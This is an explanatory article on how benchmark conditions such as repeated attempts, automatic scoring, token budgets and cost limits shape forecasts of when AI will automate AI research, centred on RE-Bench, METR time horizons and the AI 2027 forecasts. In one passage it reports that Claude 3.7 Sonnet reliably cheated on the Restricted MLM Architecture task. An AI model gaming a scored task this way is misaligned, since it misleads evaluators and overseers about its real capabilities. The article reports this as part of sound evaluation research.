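# How evaluation settings shape forecasts of automated AI research

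## From benchmark score to forecast date

Forecasts of automated AI research estimate when AI systems will be able to do the work of the engineers and scientists who build them. The date matters because AI that does AI research could help make better AI, which could then take over more of the research. Forecasters have estimated the date from expert surveys, the growth of AI companies' revenue and comparisons with the brain's computing power. Another approach starts from tests of what AI can already do.

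An evaluator runs an AI system on a set of tasks and scores the results. The evaluator chooses the conditions, such as how many tries the system gets, how much text it may write, and what hardware it may use. A forecaster then plots the scores of successive systems against time and extends the curve to a level that stands for some milestone, such as an AI that can do all of a company's programming. The forecast date is when the curve reaches that level. Someone who sees only the date cannot tell whether the AI had one try at each task or ten.

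### Two measurements

In 2024, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven tasks in machine-learning engineering, the practical work of getting models to train and run well. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives writing a training script and speeding up code as examples of this work. The tasks have no single right answer. The agent, an AI model with software that lets it run commands and edit files, typically starts from a working but mediocre solution and tries to improve it, and a program measures the result. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 61 human experts made 71 attempts at the same tasks, each lasting eight hours.

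One task may measure running time and another prediction error, so METR converts the raw results to a common scale. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. In its simplest form the conversion is

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

If a program takes 100 minutes at the start and 60 in the reference version, an agent that cuts that to 80 scores 0.5, and one that cuts it to 40 scores 1.5. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the median human expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight.

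A time horizon expresses an AI's ability in human working time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, including RE-Bench's seven, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The tasks range from picking a shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds, to projects that take eight hours or more. Agents then tried the same tasks and succeeded less often on longer ones. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. For o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, it was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter.

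A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an AI can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people METR timed started them without background, much as a new hire would.

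Kwa and colleagues also went from benchmark score to forecast date, using about the simplest method possible. The best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and they chose one month of human work, or 167 hours, as the milestone. That is about 91 times o3's horizon, or six and a half doublings. At seven months each, those doublings would take nearly four years and end in early 2029. The fitted trend line, which is somewhat below o3's horizon, gives mid-2029. Using only the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 would move the date to about 2027.

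### What the milestones mean

A one-month horizon is easy to define, but it leaves open what a company could do with such a system. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, instead defines its milestone by the work of an AI company. Its timelines supplement, by Lifland and Jurkovic, calls this milestone a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does. The system must also be fast and efficient enough that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 such agents.

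Coding in this sense includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running. A superhuman coder therefore would not fully automate research, though Lifland and Jurkovic expect it to speed research up a good deal. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, includes the ability to choose experiments.

Since December 2025 the same forecasters, who publish as the AI Futures Project, have mostly used an easier coding milestone, the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. For calculation, *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it more exactly as an AI that, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much done as the human coders would without any AI. The new milestone drops the superhuman coder's requirements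 of thirtyfold numbers and thirtyfold speed, so the difference between a superhuman coder date and an Automated Coder date reflects both a change of opinion and a change of target.

### AI 2027's two methods

One method extends the time-horizon trend. Lifland and Jurkovic start from the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes in early 2025, and take four and a half months as their median doubling time. They disagree about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median is about a month and a half of working time, and Lifland's is ten years, which allows for real projects being harder than METR's tasks. Jurkovic's target is roughly a thousand times 15 minutes, or ten doublings, which at a constant pace would take 45 months and end in late 2028. The simulation gives an earlier median, 2027, partly because it includes a 40% chance that each doubling takes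 a tenth less time than the one before, and partly because AI speeds up the research along the way. Smaller adjustments add some months for making the coder fast and cheap, and subtract about one for models companies have built but not released.

The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic fit an S-shaped curve to the record score over time, and the curve reaches 1.5 in 2026. They call this score saturation and take it as roughly the best human's level in eight hours. An AI at that level might still be far from doing a company's coding, since RE-Bench tasks are short, involve little code and come with an automatic scorer. So the forecasters list what is missing and estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's medians are 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without supplied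 tests and feedback, 1.4 for handling several connected projects, 1.7 for the company's own specialised work, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. They add up to 42.5 months, though the simulation draws each gap from a wide range and again allows for AI speeding up progress. The forecasters had reasonable data for task length and cost, but their other estimates are much closer to guesswork. Lifland still gives this method more weight than the other because he thinks it is better to model the gaps openly than to combine them all into one very long required horizon.

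The table shows the April 2025 results as the median forecast year for the arrival of the superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets. The last column combines the views of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, and the last row allows for influences outside both models, such as geopolitics and the wider economy.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
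| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no estimate |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The year in the scenario's title was the one Kokotajlo and colleagues considered most likely, as they later explained, and their medians were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year and its median can easily be years apart.

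The forecasters have revised these figures several times. Corrections in May 2025 moved Lifland's two model medians to 2029 and 2030. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor, and the AI Futures Project attributes more of that shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up research than to new evidence. In April 2026, after progress in coding exceeded their expectations, the forecasters moved the dates earlier, to an Automated Coder median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then added programmers' measured speed-up and company revenue as alternatives to the time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

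### Affordance settings

An affordance setting is a condition that an evaluation fixes for the AI. Five of them bear on forecasts of this kind:

- Attempts: the evaluator may count a single try at each task, or let the agent make several and keep the best, a practice called best-of-k.
- Feedback: a scoring function may tell the agent how good its current solution is, or the agent may have to judge for itself.
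- Tokens, the word-sized or smaller pieces of text in which a language model reads and writes: a token budget caps how many the agent may use in one attempt.
- Running cost: the evaluator may spend much less on the agent than a person would earn for the same task, or much more.
- Experiment compute: this is the hardware time for training and testing models in the course of the task, as distinct from the hardware that runs the agent.

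An invented task, using the program that runs for 100 minutes at the start and 60 in the reference version, shows how much the first two can matter. Suppose that in each attempt an agent has a 10% chance of finding a clever redesign that cuts the time to 52 minutes (a score of 1.2), a 40% chance of finding a modest fix that cuts it to 80 (0.5), and a 50% chance of making no improvement (0). An evaluator who allows one attempt will record an average score of 0.32. If the evaluator instead allows eight attempts and uses a scoring function to pick the best, the chance that at least one finds the redesign is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and the average score rises to 0.90. If experts did as well on this task as they do on RE-Bench as a whole, the agent would score well below the median expert's 0.66 with one attempt and well above it with eight.

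Real benchmarks show a similar but smaller effect. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 past data-science competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts. Zhang and colleagues report that with eight attempts at each competition, it reached that standard at least once in 34.1% of competitions. If every attempt had had the same 16.9% chance, that share would have been 77%. The gain was smaller because competitions differ, and repetition helps little where the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

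The right figure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who tests whether an AI could help with a cyberattack has good reason to seek an upper bound, because an attacker can try many times and may need only one success, and because an underestimate could put a dangerous system into use without safeguards. Kwa and colleagues point out that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities. A forecaster of automated research needs to know what the AI will typically get done in an ordinary week at a company that pays for every run and cannot always tell which of eight results is best. The forecaster should still assume that the company has worked hard to get the most out of its models, since the forecast is about such companies.

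Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made one forecast from simple agents and another that included the best public results. Their simple agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software. The best public agent using the same model solved 62.2%. The trend for simple agents reached 90% in January 2028, and the trend that included the best public agents reached it around March 2026. Affordances don't explain all of this gap of nearly two years, because the best agents often had prompts tailored to the benchmark as well as more computation. Forecasts for RE-Bench also differed. Pimpale and colleagues used scores that METR had obtained with little effort to bring out the models' best performance, and expected a score of 1 around December 2026. Lifland and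 Jurkovic used best-of-k scores and projected 1.5 within 2026. The two teams also extrapolated in different ways, so the settings can explain only part of the disagreement.

A setting is generous if it gives the AI more than it would have in the work being forecast, and restrictive if it gives less. Whether the setting is fair to the human participants is a separate question. METR generally gives the people it times the same instructions and affordances as the agents, and Lifland and Jurkovic accept best-of-k on RE-Bench because the human experts could see their scores too. This makes the comparison fair, but it can still be a poor guide to research projects where neither people nor AI have a scorer.

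An evaluation can also be generous in one respect and restrictive in another. Suppose the clever redesign in the invented task takes a lot of trial and error, and a tight token budget runs out before the agent finishes it, leaving only the modest fix. The average scores are then as follows.

| | Ample tokens | Tight token budget |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Best of eight attempts | 0.90 | 0.50 |

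If the real job allows one attempt and ample tokens, a forecaster needs the 0.32 figure. An evaluation with a tight token budget will produce a score that is too low with one attempt and too high with eight, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone. METR's early time-horizon measurements similarly combined a setting that could raise scores with one that could lower them. A program marked every task, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is rare in realistic work. But by Lifland and Jurkovic's rough reading of METR's data, the agents cost about one-thirtieth as much as people on the median task, so a company willing to pay human rates could have let them do far more work.

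## Attempts and time in the RE-Bench saturation milestone

In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, all the gaps come after the date when an AI saturates RE-Bench, so if saturation arrives six months later than expected, the superhuman coder also arrives roughly six months later. The saturation threshold of 1.5 represents the best human's work in eight hours. But the AI scores that Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolate come from agents with 16 hours per task. An agent can divide those hours among several attempts, and only the best attempt counts.

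### Where the threshold of 1.5 comes from

METR estimated a range for the highest achievable score on each of the seven tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, which gave 1.67. They set saturation lower, at 1.5, to be sure an AI could reach it.

The midpoints vary widely around the average. Two are about 2.3, and the other five lie between 1.2 and 1.6. On four of the seven tasks the midpoint is below 1.5, so an AI that averages 1.5 probably has to do extremely well on the two tasks with the most room. The choice of tasks therefore affects how hard the threshold is to reach. The five lowest midpoints average 1.4, and the five highest average 1.8. The forecast uses only five of the tasks, and Google DeepMind later tested its models on a different five.

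*RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025) reports that 82% of eight-hour human attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution, which scores 1. The median score was 0.66 and the 90th percentile was about 1.22. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that a score of 1.5 beats more than about 95% of attempts.

Averaging 1.5 across tasks is harder than reaching it once, because a person can score 1.5 on a single task through luck or because that task allows high scores. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore equate an average of 1.5 with the best human, not just with someone in the top 5%. This is an informed estimate, because nobody has measured the best human's average directly. The 61 experts made only 71 attempts, so at least 51 of them made just one. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch writes that his team roughly agreed with this part of the forecast.

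### The fitted curve

Benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a maximum. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that RE-Bench will follow this pattern and fit a logistic curve to the record score over time:

score at time t = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

L is the limit that the curve approaches, r sets its steepness, and m is the date at which the score reaches half of L. The record in early 2025 was about 0.6, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved with best-of-k. The forecasters couldn't estimate L from scores that low, so they assumed a normal distribution for it, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The resulting curves reach 1.5 in 2026, and changing L by 0.25 moves that date by about half a year.

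A limit of 2.0 is hard to reconcile with the 1.67 that the same forecasters got by averaging the ceilings. When the curve passes 1.5, it is rising at three quarters of its maximum rate if L is 2.0, but only a little over a third if L is 1.67. By the forecasters' rule of thumb, the lower limit would delay saturation by about eight months. Other estimates of the limit are higher than 1.67. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, averaged the maximum score on each task and got 1.82, while *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* puts the maximum at around 2.0.

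The 80% interval around Lifland and Jurkovic's curve reflects only their uncertainty about L. They say it doesn't represent their full uncertainty, and it leaves out the possibility that progress doesn't follow a logistic curve. They also expected progress to be slightly slower than the curve predicts, since METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. For the simulation, they used wider ranges based on judgement.

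### What repeated attempts add

Best-of-k scoring raises an agent's expected score even if the agent doesn't improve. Let F(x) be the chance that one attempt scores x or less. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the best of k attempts scores x or less is F(x)^k, because all k must score x or less. As k grows, this chance shrinks for every x below the agent's maximum, so the expected best score rises.

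The first row of the table gives the chances that a hypothetical agent scores 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 on a single attempt. It has a 90% chance of scoring 0.8 or less. The chance that four attempts all score 0.8 or less is 0.9⁴, or 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that at least one scores 1.2 or more. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Attempts | Best is 0 | Best is 0.4 | Best is 0.8 | Best is 1.2 | Best is 1.6 | Average best score |
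|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3% | 21% | 42% | 27% | 8% | 0.86 |
| 16 | under 1% | under 1% | 18% | 54% | 28% | 1.24 |

With one attempt, this agent scores well below the median expert's eight-hour score. With four it scores above the median, and with 16 it reaches about the experts' 90th percentile. More attempts help because the agent's scores vary, so an agent that scored 0.41 every time would gain nothing from them.

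The agent also needs a way to recognise its best attempt. If it submitted one of its 16 solutions at random, its average score would fall back to 0.41. If it could identify the best one half the time and otherwise picked at random, it would average 0.82. On most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can run the scoring function as it works and keep whatever scores highest. Jurkovic guesses that best-of-k is worth four to eight months of progress on the RE-Bench score.

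Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two tasks. In Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can't see its score while it works, and models succeed by chance often enough that the forecasters considered the task unsuitable for best-of-k. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, then 16 guesses have an 81% chance of including a right one, and an evaluator who keeps the best one will credit the agent with knowledge it doesn't have. They dropped the other task, Restricted MLM Architecture, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR hadn't found a prompt that made the model attempt it honestly.

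A 16-hour budget allows two attempts of eight hours, eight of two hours, or 32 of half an hour. The best split depends on whether the agent gains more from continuing an attempt or from starting a new one. The experts' median score rose more than fivefold between the second hour and the eighth, but early agents did not gain much from continuing.

Wijk and colleagues compared AI agents and human experts at several time budgets, using best-of-k for the agents. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over different attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents date from 2024 and current ones are much better, but the comparison shows that the time budget can determine which group scores higher. Forecasters predicting when AI will match the best human therefore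 have to choose a budget, and the date depends on their choice.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

To judge whether an AI has reached 1.5, Lifland and Jurkovic borrowed the rules of a forecasting survey. In the survey, described in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people predicted how far AI would get by the end of that year. The survey covered the original seven RE-Bench tasks, while the forecast applies the same rules to fewer tasks. Developers may give the AI tools and use any technique that improves its answers, if they meet two conditions.

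One condition is human cost parity, which means the AI's computing power may not cost more than paying a person to do the same task to the same level. This is clear enough for a task that people routinely complete, but vague for a score of 1.5. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, eight hours of the best human's time would cost $800. If an employer instead hired ordinary experts until one reached 1.5, and one eight-hour attempt in 20 succeeded, the expected cost would be $16,000. The rules require the evaluator to add the extra cost of success where people fail, which suggests using the larger sum. But the detailed procedure for adding up human costs depends on counting the questions an AI solves, and RE-Bench tasks have no point at which they count as solved.

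The other condition rules out any systematic and unfair advantage over the people who took the test, such as internet access they didn't have. Automatic grading of several outputs would also break this rule if the people had no access to grading. The survey still allows best-of-k on RE-Bench because the experts could check their own loss or running time.

Agents used the scorer far more often than human experts did, though both had equal access to it. In their contribution to the timelines forecast, FutureSearch's forecasters cite rates of 25.3 and 36.8 scorer calls an hour for agents and 3.4 for experts. At those rates, an agent would check its score about 400 to 590 times in 16 hours, and an expert about 27 times in eight hours. FutureSearch adds that a substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting the starting solution's parameters, an approach that depends heavily on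 frequent scoring.

An evaluator can reasonably accept best-of-k when people have the same scorer and the same number of hours. Nothing in the rates suggests that the experts were short of access, and making and testing changes quickly is a real ability. People can also try several ideas in eight hours and keep the best, so their scores already involve some selection.

The forecast gives agents 16 hours but compares them with a human benchmark set in eight. If the experts also had 16 hours, split into two separate attempts with the better one counting, their median result would equal the 71st percentile of single attempts. That is a little below 1, since 24% of attempts reached 1, whereas the median for one attempt is 0.66. With four attempts, or 32 hours, the median would be about 1.1. These figures are rough because they pool attempts at different tasks, but they show that people also benefit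 from best-of-k.

Best-of-k also affects the next step of the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that an agent saturating RE-Bench would match the best human on eight-hour tasks about 60% of the time. They derive from this an 80% time horizon of about two and a half hours, which is the starting point for their forecast of progress to longer tasks.

If the 60% describes the best of several attempts, a single attempt succeeds much less often. With four independent attempts, each would need only about a 20% chance of success to give 60% overall, and with 16 attempts, about 6%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true single-attempt rates would be higher. Still, an agent that got only one attempt would start from a shorter horizon. Each halving of the starting horizon adds one doubling time to the forecast, and the forecasters' median doubling time at that stage is three months.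 Later in the forecast, they add months for missing feedback, partly to allow for the loss of best-of-k, so the forecast already includes some of this correction.

### Scores since the forecast

RE-Bench scores rose quickly during 2025, from a record of 0.61 at the end of 2024. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* cites METR's finding that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, passed the human median across five tasks when given 32 hours in total. The most detailed account of a later result is in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, which Google DeepMind published in November 2025 to show whether its new model could automate AI research. The evaluation's settings differed from the forecast's in several ways.

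| | Human experts | Saturation forecast | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks left out | none | Scaling Law Experiment, Restricted MLM Architecture | Finetune GPT-2 for QA, Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest |
| Time per task | 8 hours | 16 hours in total | 32 hours in total |
| Attempts | one | best-of-k | best of 16, two hours each |
| Cost limit | not applicable | a human's wages | none given |

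Google DeepMind left out two tasks because they require internet access. Its remaining five include both tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic rejected, so the two sets share only three. To account for luck in Scaling Law Experiment, the company used the average of the attempts instead of the best. This is stricter than best-of-k and closer to what a researcher without a scorer could expect.

For the other four tasks, the company ran the model 24 times, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from those runs, and recorded the highest score in each sample. This technique, called bootstrapping, estimates the best score from 16 runs, with a margin of error. The estimate depends heavily on a few good runs. If the company drew the samples with replacement, as is usual, the single best run appears in about half of them and sets the score each time.

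Epoch AI resolved the forecasting survey using a score of 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, very close to the respondents' median forecast of 1.1. Google DeepMind later reported the model's score as 1.04. At the average pace of 2025, the difference equals a little over two months of progress. Epoch AI also notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, so the best score achievable at the time may have been above both figures.

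Forecasters who expected faster or slower progress were less accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, predicted more progress on RE-Bench in 2025 than occurred. Pimpale and colleagues expected progress to be slower than it was. Gemini 3 Pro reached a score of 1 about 13 months before their projected date, though its 16 attempts per task probably account for part of the difference.

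The score had risen again by February 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on reasoning. On one task the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds that the human reference solution takes. Its average was still below the level at which Google DeepMind would issue an early warning that a model might soon automate the work of its research teams.

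The rise from 1.04 to 1.27 reflects a better model and probably more computation per attempt. The model card gives no cost for the RE-Bench runs, so a reader can't tell whether the runs met human cost parity. In the company's cybersecurity tests, Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the evaluators accounted for running costs. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relied on the Gemini 3.1 Pro results and reported no new RE-Bench score.

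Jurkovic's 80% range for the date of saturation ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch shared a range of September 2025 to January 2031. Both ranges come from lognormal distributions. If those distributions start at the forecast's publication in April 2025, Jurkovic's median falls around the end of 2025 and Lifland's in October 2026.

None of these reports gives a score under the forecast's conditions (the same five tasks, 16 hours per task and human cost parity), so they don't show which forecaster was closer. As a rough estimate that ignores the differences in settings, a logistic curve with a limit of 2.0 that passes through 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.27 in February 2026 reaches 1.5 around August 2026. With a limit of 1.67, it reaches 1.5 around the start of November. Both dates are at least eight months later than Jurkovic's median and within three months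 of Lifland's. The 32-hour budget probably makes them too early for saturation under the forecast's rules, while the lack of published scores from other companies' models may make them too late.

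## Automatic scoring, and research work that lacks it

Engineers at an AI company often have no scoring function like RE-Bench's. If a colleague asks for a more reliable data pipeline, for example, the engineer has to find out what the colleague means by "reliable", build something, and judge whether it is good enough. Lifland and Jurkovic place seven gaps between saturation and the superhuman coder, and the one they call "feedback loops" covers the time an AI would need to learn this kind of work.

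Lifland and Jurkovic define each gap by what the AI can do before and after crossing it. Just before this gap, the AI can complete projects that take people about a month and that change more than 20,000 lines of code in files totalling more than 500,000 lines. It succeeds 80% of the time when given clear instructions and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves correctly. To cross the gap, it must do the same work with no tests supplied and "only a vague high-level description of what the project should deliver". It must therefore check its own work and figure out what its colleagues want.

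The forecasters disagree widely about how long this would take. The figures are in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for the feedback gap | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| 80% interval | 0.8 to 45 | 0.5 to 18 | 1.7 to 58 |
| Sum of the medians for all seven gaps | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Feedback gap as a share of that sum | 14% | 9% | 25% |

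The shares are only a guide, because each gap has a long tail of high values, which usually makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians. Lifland's estimate of the feedback gap has a median of 6 months but a mean of about 21, and his distribution implies a nearly one-in-four chance that the gap is at least as large as FutureSearch's median.

FutureSearch's stated median of 18.3 months for this gap doesn't quite match its interval of 1.7 to 58 months under the lognormal distribution used in the simulation. The median of a lognormal is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which here is √(1.7 × 58), or about 10 months. FutureSearch's figures combine the views of two forecasters, so they need not be lognormal, but a simulation that used only the interval would have contained a much smaller gap than the stated one.

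Schwarz calls this gap FutureSearch's biggest disagreement with the other two forecasters. It accounts for about 12 of the 32 months between FutureSearch's total and Lifland's.

### What a scorer is used for

An agent without an automatic scorer can write its own tests, but those tests depend on its understanding of the request. If it has misunderstood what its colleague wanted, its code may pass every test and still be wrong.

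Developers also use scorers in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. This has worked well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. A model may therefore do badly at unscored work partly because it has had little training on it.

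Evaluators need automatic scorers too, because they have many results to grade. METR runs an agent six times on each task, or about 1,000 times in total. If a person needed half an hour to judge each run, grading one model would take about three months of full-time work. Evaluators therefore tend to choose tasks with clear criteria for success, even though much real work has no such criteria.

An evaluator could measure part of the gap by hiding the scorer on RE-Bench and seeing how far the results fall. The drop would show how much agents rely on the scorer while they work. The experiment would miss the rest of the gap because the tasks would still have a clear numerical goal and be of a kind that developers can easily train on.

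### How the forecasters arrived at their figures

Jurkovic starts with his guess of four to eight months for best-of-k. He thinks this captures about a third of the feedback gap, which makes the gap 12 to 24 months. He expects an AI that can already handle very long projects with millions of lines of code to have closed about half of that gap, leaving 6 to 12 months.

The median he entered is 3 months, half the bottom of that range. His distribution gives a 69% chance that the gap is shorter than 6 months, the lowest value his reasoning supports. He says that training on easily checked tasks may carry over well to other tasks, but he uses this to justify a lower bottom end for his interval, not a lower median. He describes the current number as mostly an intuitive guess. If he had entered 8.5 months, the midpoint of his range on a logarithmic scale, his total would have risen from about 33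 months to 38.

Lifland multiplies three ranges:

- Removing best-of-k and other intermediate feedback adds 1 to 18 months.
- That step is 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so the full distance is several times longer.
- By then the AI will have covered 50% to 90% of the distance through its work on large coding projects, so 10% to 50% remains.

Lifland writes that the second range means multiplying by 2 to 10. But a step that is 5% of the way implies multiplying by 20. This looks like a slip in the text, because his published figures match the larger number. If each range is the 80% interval of an independent lognormal distribution, the midpoints give

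4.2 × 6.3 × 0.22 ≈ 6 months

and the 80% interval for the product is 0.8 to 45 months, exactly as in his entry. Multiplying by 2 to 10 instead would have given a median of 4.2 months and an interval of 0.7 to 27. So Lifland's entry does follow from his reasoning, though all three ranges are guesses.

Both forecasters deduct a large amount for what the AI learns while crossing the earlier gaps. The table uses the midpoint of each range.

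| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the deduction | 27 months | 17 months |
| Share left after the deduction | 22% | 50% |
| Gap after the deduction | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| Published median | 6 months | 3 months |

Without the deduction, their gaps would be 27 and 17 months, on either side of FutureSearch's 18.3. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much an AI that can complete month-long projects with tests still has to learn to complete them without tests.

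FutureSearch thinks AI has more to learn before it can work without automatic scoring than the other forecasters do. Its forecasters accept that planning skills gained in closing the earlier gaps will help, and that the restriction to coding makes fast progress more plausible. But they point out that agents on RE-Bench relied on the scorer much more than people did. They also expect real projects to require understanding what dozens of colleagues want, which is often unstated and keeps changing.

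Schwarz also argues that if a project takes people six months, developers may need about six months to produce a training example of it or to verify an AI's attempt, so building an AI that can do such projects is unlikely to take much less time than that. This would be a serious obstacle if developers needed several consecutive rounds of new examples, since three rounds would take 18 months. But a company can collect many examples at the same time, and it already has records of its past projects, so the argument supports a gap of at least several months better than it supports one of 18 months. FutureSearch gives no calculation for its figure.

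### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks in METR's collection for messiness, meaning how much they shared the untidy features of real work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance improved at a similar pace on both these and the tidier ones. Lifland and Jurkovic recommend this measure for future work on the feedback gap and say they ran out of time to explore it.

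Jurkovic used the published results to estimate how far behind agents were on messier tasks. He took the best success rate any model had reached on the messier tasks and looked up when a model had first passed that rate on the less messy ones.

| Task length | Best success rate on messier tasks | When models passed it on less messy tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | about 60% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | November 2023 (a version of GPT-4) | 15 months |
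| Over an hour | about 10% (o1, December 2024) | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 7 months |

Jurkovic considers the longer tasks more representative of the work in question, which favours the 7-month figure. But that figure is also the less reliable of the two, because a 10% success rate rests on few successes. Halving the 7 months, as he halved his other estimate, would give 3.5 months, close to the 3 he entered, though he does not say that he did this.

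The lag could overstate or understate the feedback gap. Messiness covers more than missing feedback, so some of the lag has other causes. But METR graded even the messier tasks with a program, so the comparison includes only tasks with a checkable answer, and agents may be further behind on work that has none.

The similar pace of improvement matters as much as the lag. If agents improve equally fast on messy and tidy work, a forecaster can estimate when they will reach a given level on messy work by adding a fixed number of months to the date for tidy work, as Lifland and Jurkovic do. If agents improve more slowly on messy work, the delay grows with the difficulty of the milestone.

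### Passing the tests and doing the job

A program can check whether code produces the right output, but it usually can't check whether the code is easy to read, fits the rest of the project or solves the problem a colleague had in mind. METR has compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which people judge the work as a whole, and reports that agents do substantially worse under holistic scoring. This drop is separate from cheating, which METR's reviewers look for before they calculate a time horizon.

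A moderate rejection rate can greatly shorten a time horizon. Suppose a reviewer accepts five out of every eight solutions that pass the tests, regardless of task length. For half of an agent's solutions to be accepted, 80% must pass the tests. The agent's 50% horizon for acceptable work is therefore its 80% horizon for passing the tests, which is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon for passing them. If the reviewer accepted only half of the passing solutions, the agent would have to pass every time, and the curve that METR fits does not reach 100% at any task length.

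A fivefold reduction is 2.3 doublings, or about ten months at the forecasters' median doubling time of four and a half months. That is longer than either Lifland's or Jurkovic's feedback gap.

The loss may be smaller in practice. A rejected solution can still be useful if someone can fix it in a few minutes. Some rejections also come from conventions that nobody told the agent about, and a company could put those in the instructions. But a superhuman coder has to do the whole job, including the part that a reviewer would otherwise finish.

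### Tasks that need judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on work that is harder to score. METR had added tasks that take people much longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, a collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

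Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, after being "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of useful designs. Perhaps the bar is lower than what METR's staff would use in their own work. The models still improved over the year, even though nobody can check an evaluation design automatically.

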